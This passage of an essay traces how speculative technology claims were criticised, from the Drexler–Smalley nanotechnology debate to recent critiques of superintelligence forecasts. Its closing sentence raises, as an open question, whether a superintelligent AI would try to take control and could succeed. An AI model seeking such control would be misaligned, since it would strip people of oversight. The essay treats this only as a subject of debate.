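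Smalley answered that the reactions that would work reliably might make "a very, very short list". This was his best objection, because Drexler's proposal depended on many very reliable reactions. If making a part takes a million steps and each succeeds 99.9999% of the time, only about 37% of the parts will be perfect. Drexler expected reliability comparable to that of a computer's switches, and planned for backup parts when something failed. The article illustrated one reaction he had proposed for depositing carbon, but the letters contain no list of reactions with measured error rates. Steven Edwards, who wrote a history of the field, complained that *Nanosystems* described a manipulator arm of four million atoms without saying which atoms they were.

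Instead of discussing particular reactions, Smalley then wrote that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

Both also worried about the public. Smalley believed that talk of dangerous self-replicating machines threatened support for nanotechnology research. Drexler believed that false assurances that such machines were impossible would cause a backlash and leave the United States unprepared. Each had a reason to want to win the debate quickly, but working through a list of chemical reactions would have taken years.

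The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology since he first explained it rigorously. That is fair with respect to Smalley's finger argument, but it wrongly puts the burden of proof on critics. An absence of refutations does not show that a machine can be built, and it was up to Drexler to run experiments to answer Smalley's question about reliable reactions.

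Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress also wanted an answer. The National Research Council took up the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006), as part of a review of federal nanotechnology research. Its committee held a workshop with experts in February 2005 and divided the problem into two parts. One was self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves. The committee found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices but not yet demonstrated for complex ones, according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The institute was not a neutral source, because Drexler co-founded it.

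The other part was closer to Drexler's proposal. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed that such a system would achieve. It did not declare the system impossible, and it favored funding experiments to test the theory. Its conclusions did not fully support either man's claims. Smalley died in October 2005, before the review appeared. Nobody has built Drexler's factory since, but this is weak evidence that it is impossible, because nobody has made the large, coordinated effort he called for.

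The committee made more progress than the letters had, largely because it had no reputation to defend in the dispute and could say "not yet known". The singularity debate had no comparable review in those years. Chalmers's symposium came closest, but Chalmers himself judged how well his critics had answered his argument.

### Was the criticism there all along?

Some people deny that criticism was scarce. When Garfinkel suggested that the classic arguments had escaped scrutiny, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected that its members had noticed many of the problems, and he listed several of his own posts. Garfinkel agreed that he had not been the first and said that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier.

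The demand for better critics could also be hard to satisfy. In the discussion of Garfinkel's talk, a man with a doctorate in semiconductors, a job in machine learning and a prize for forecasting technology offered to help as a skeptic. Someone replied that a serious critic should also expect to defend or revise the criticism after others responded, and still care about the outcome two years later. Another skeptic then said he found it frustratingly hard to get anyone to answer what he had already written, and the person who had set the conditions admitted to not having read much of it.

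The conditions are reasonable, since most of the progress in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate came from replies to replies. But they favor people who already spend time in the same circles. One participant in the discussion said that the best criticism came from people who broadly accepted *Superintelligence* and disagreed about details. A community that judges criticism this way will find few good critics who reject its starting assumptions. Chalmers's count of the skeptics who engaged with him in detail depends on a similar judgment.

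Other critics reject those assumptions entirely and study the movement around advanced AI as a social and political project. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the goal of building human-level AI grew out of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, belief in the singularity, and effective altruism. They traced these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the pursuit of such AI concentrates power and harms marginalized people while its developers talk about safety.

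Defenders have replied that the group includes people who want opposite things, such as racing to build superintelligence and banning it. They also say that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Both replies are sound when applied to the intelligence explosion. Whether AI can improve itself at an accelerating rate doesn't depend on what the first people to predict it believed about heredity.

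Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that these replies don't address. They said that engineers can test a system built for a specific task but can't adequately test one that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it should do. They recommended building AI for well-defined purposes. Karnofsky had made a related point in 2012, when he said that even an expertly checked design would be too dangerous without a way to test it. People who worry about superintelligence could accept much of this argument, but disputes about eugenics and motives have drawn attention away from it.

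Garfinkel thought that interest in AI had become part of the effective altruism community's culture, and that non-experts might keep quiet for fear of sounding ignorant. Both points are reasons to be careful about treating agreement within the community as independent support for the arguments about AI, though neither refutes those arguments.

### How much has changed by 2026

As late as 2023, Michael Nielsen, one of the commentators on Vernor Vinge in 1998, could not find a work that argued, in as much depth as the best warnings about superintelligence, that it would pose mostly ordinary risks. He thought "the sky is not falling" was not an obvious subject for a serious book.

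Since then, detailed criticism has become much easier to find. David Thorstad stated precisely which growth claim he rejected, titotal checked the code behind *AI 2027*, and "AI as Normal Technology" offered a full alternative account of how AI will affect society. All three drew substantial responses, in which the other side corrected errors, conceded points or wrote a joint statement with the critics.

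Stigma has declined, since leading journals now publish on the singularity and thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys about human-level AI. But the arguments also became more precise over the same period, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. The critique by titotal suggests that precision matters a lot, since an outsider found serious faults in the forecasters' model within about two months of its publication.

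The new criticism is strongest on how soon human-level AI will arrive and how quickly it will improve, where critics have data and equations to examine. It is weaker on whether a superintelligent AI would try to take control and whether it could succeed.
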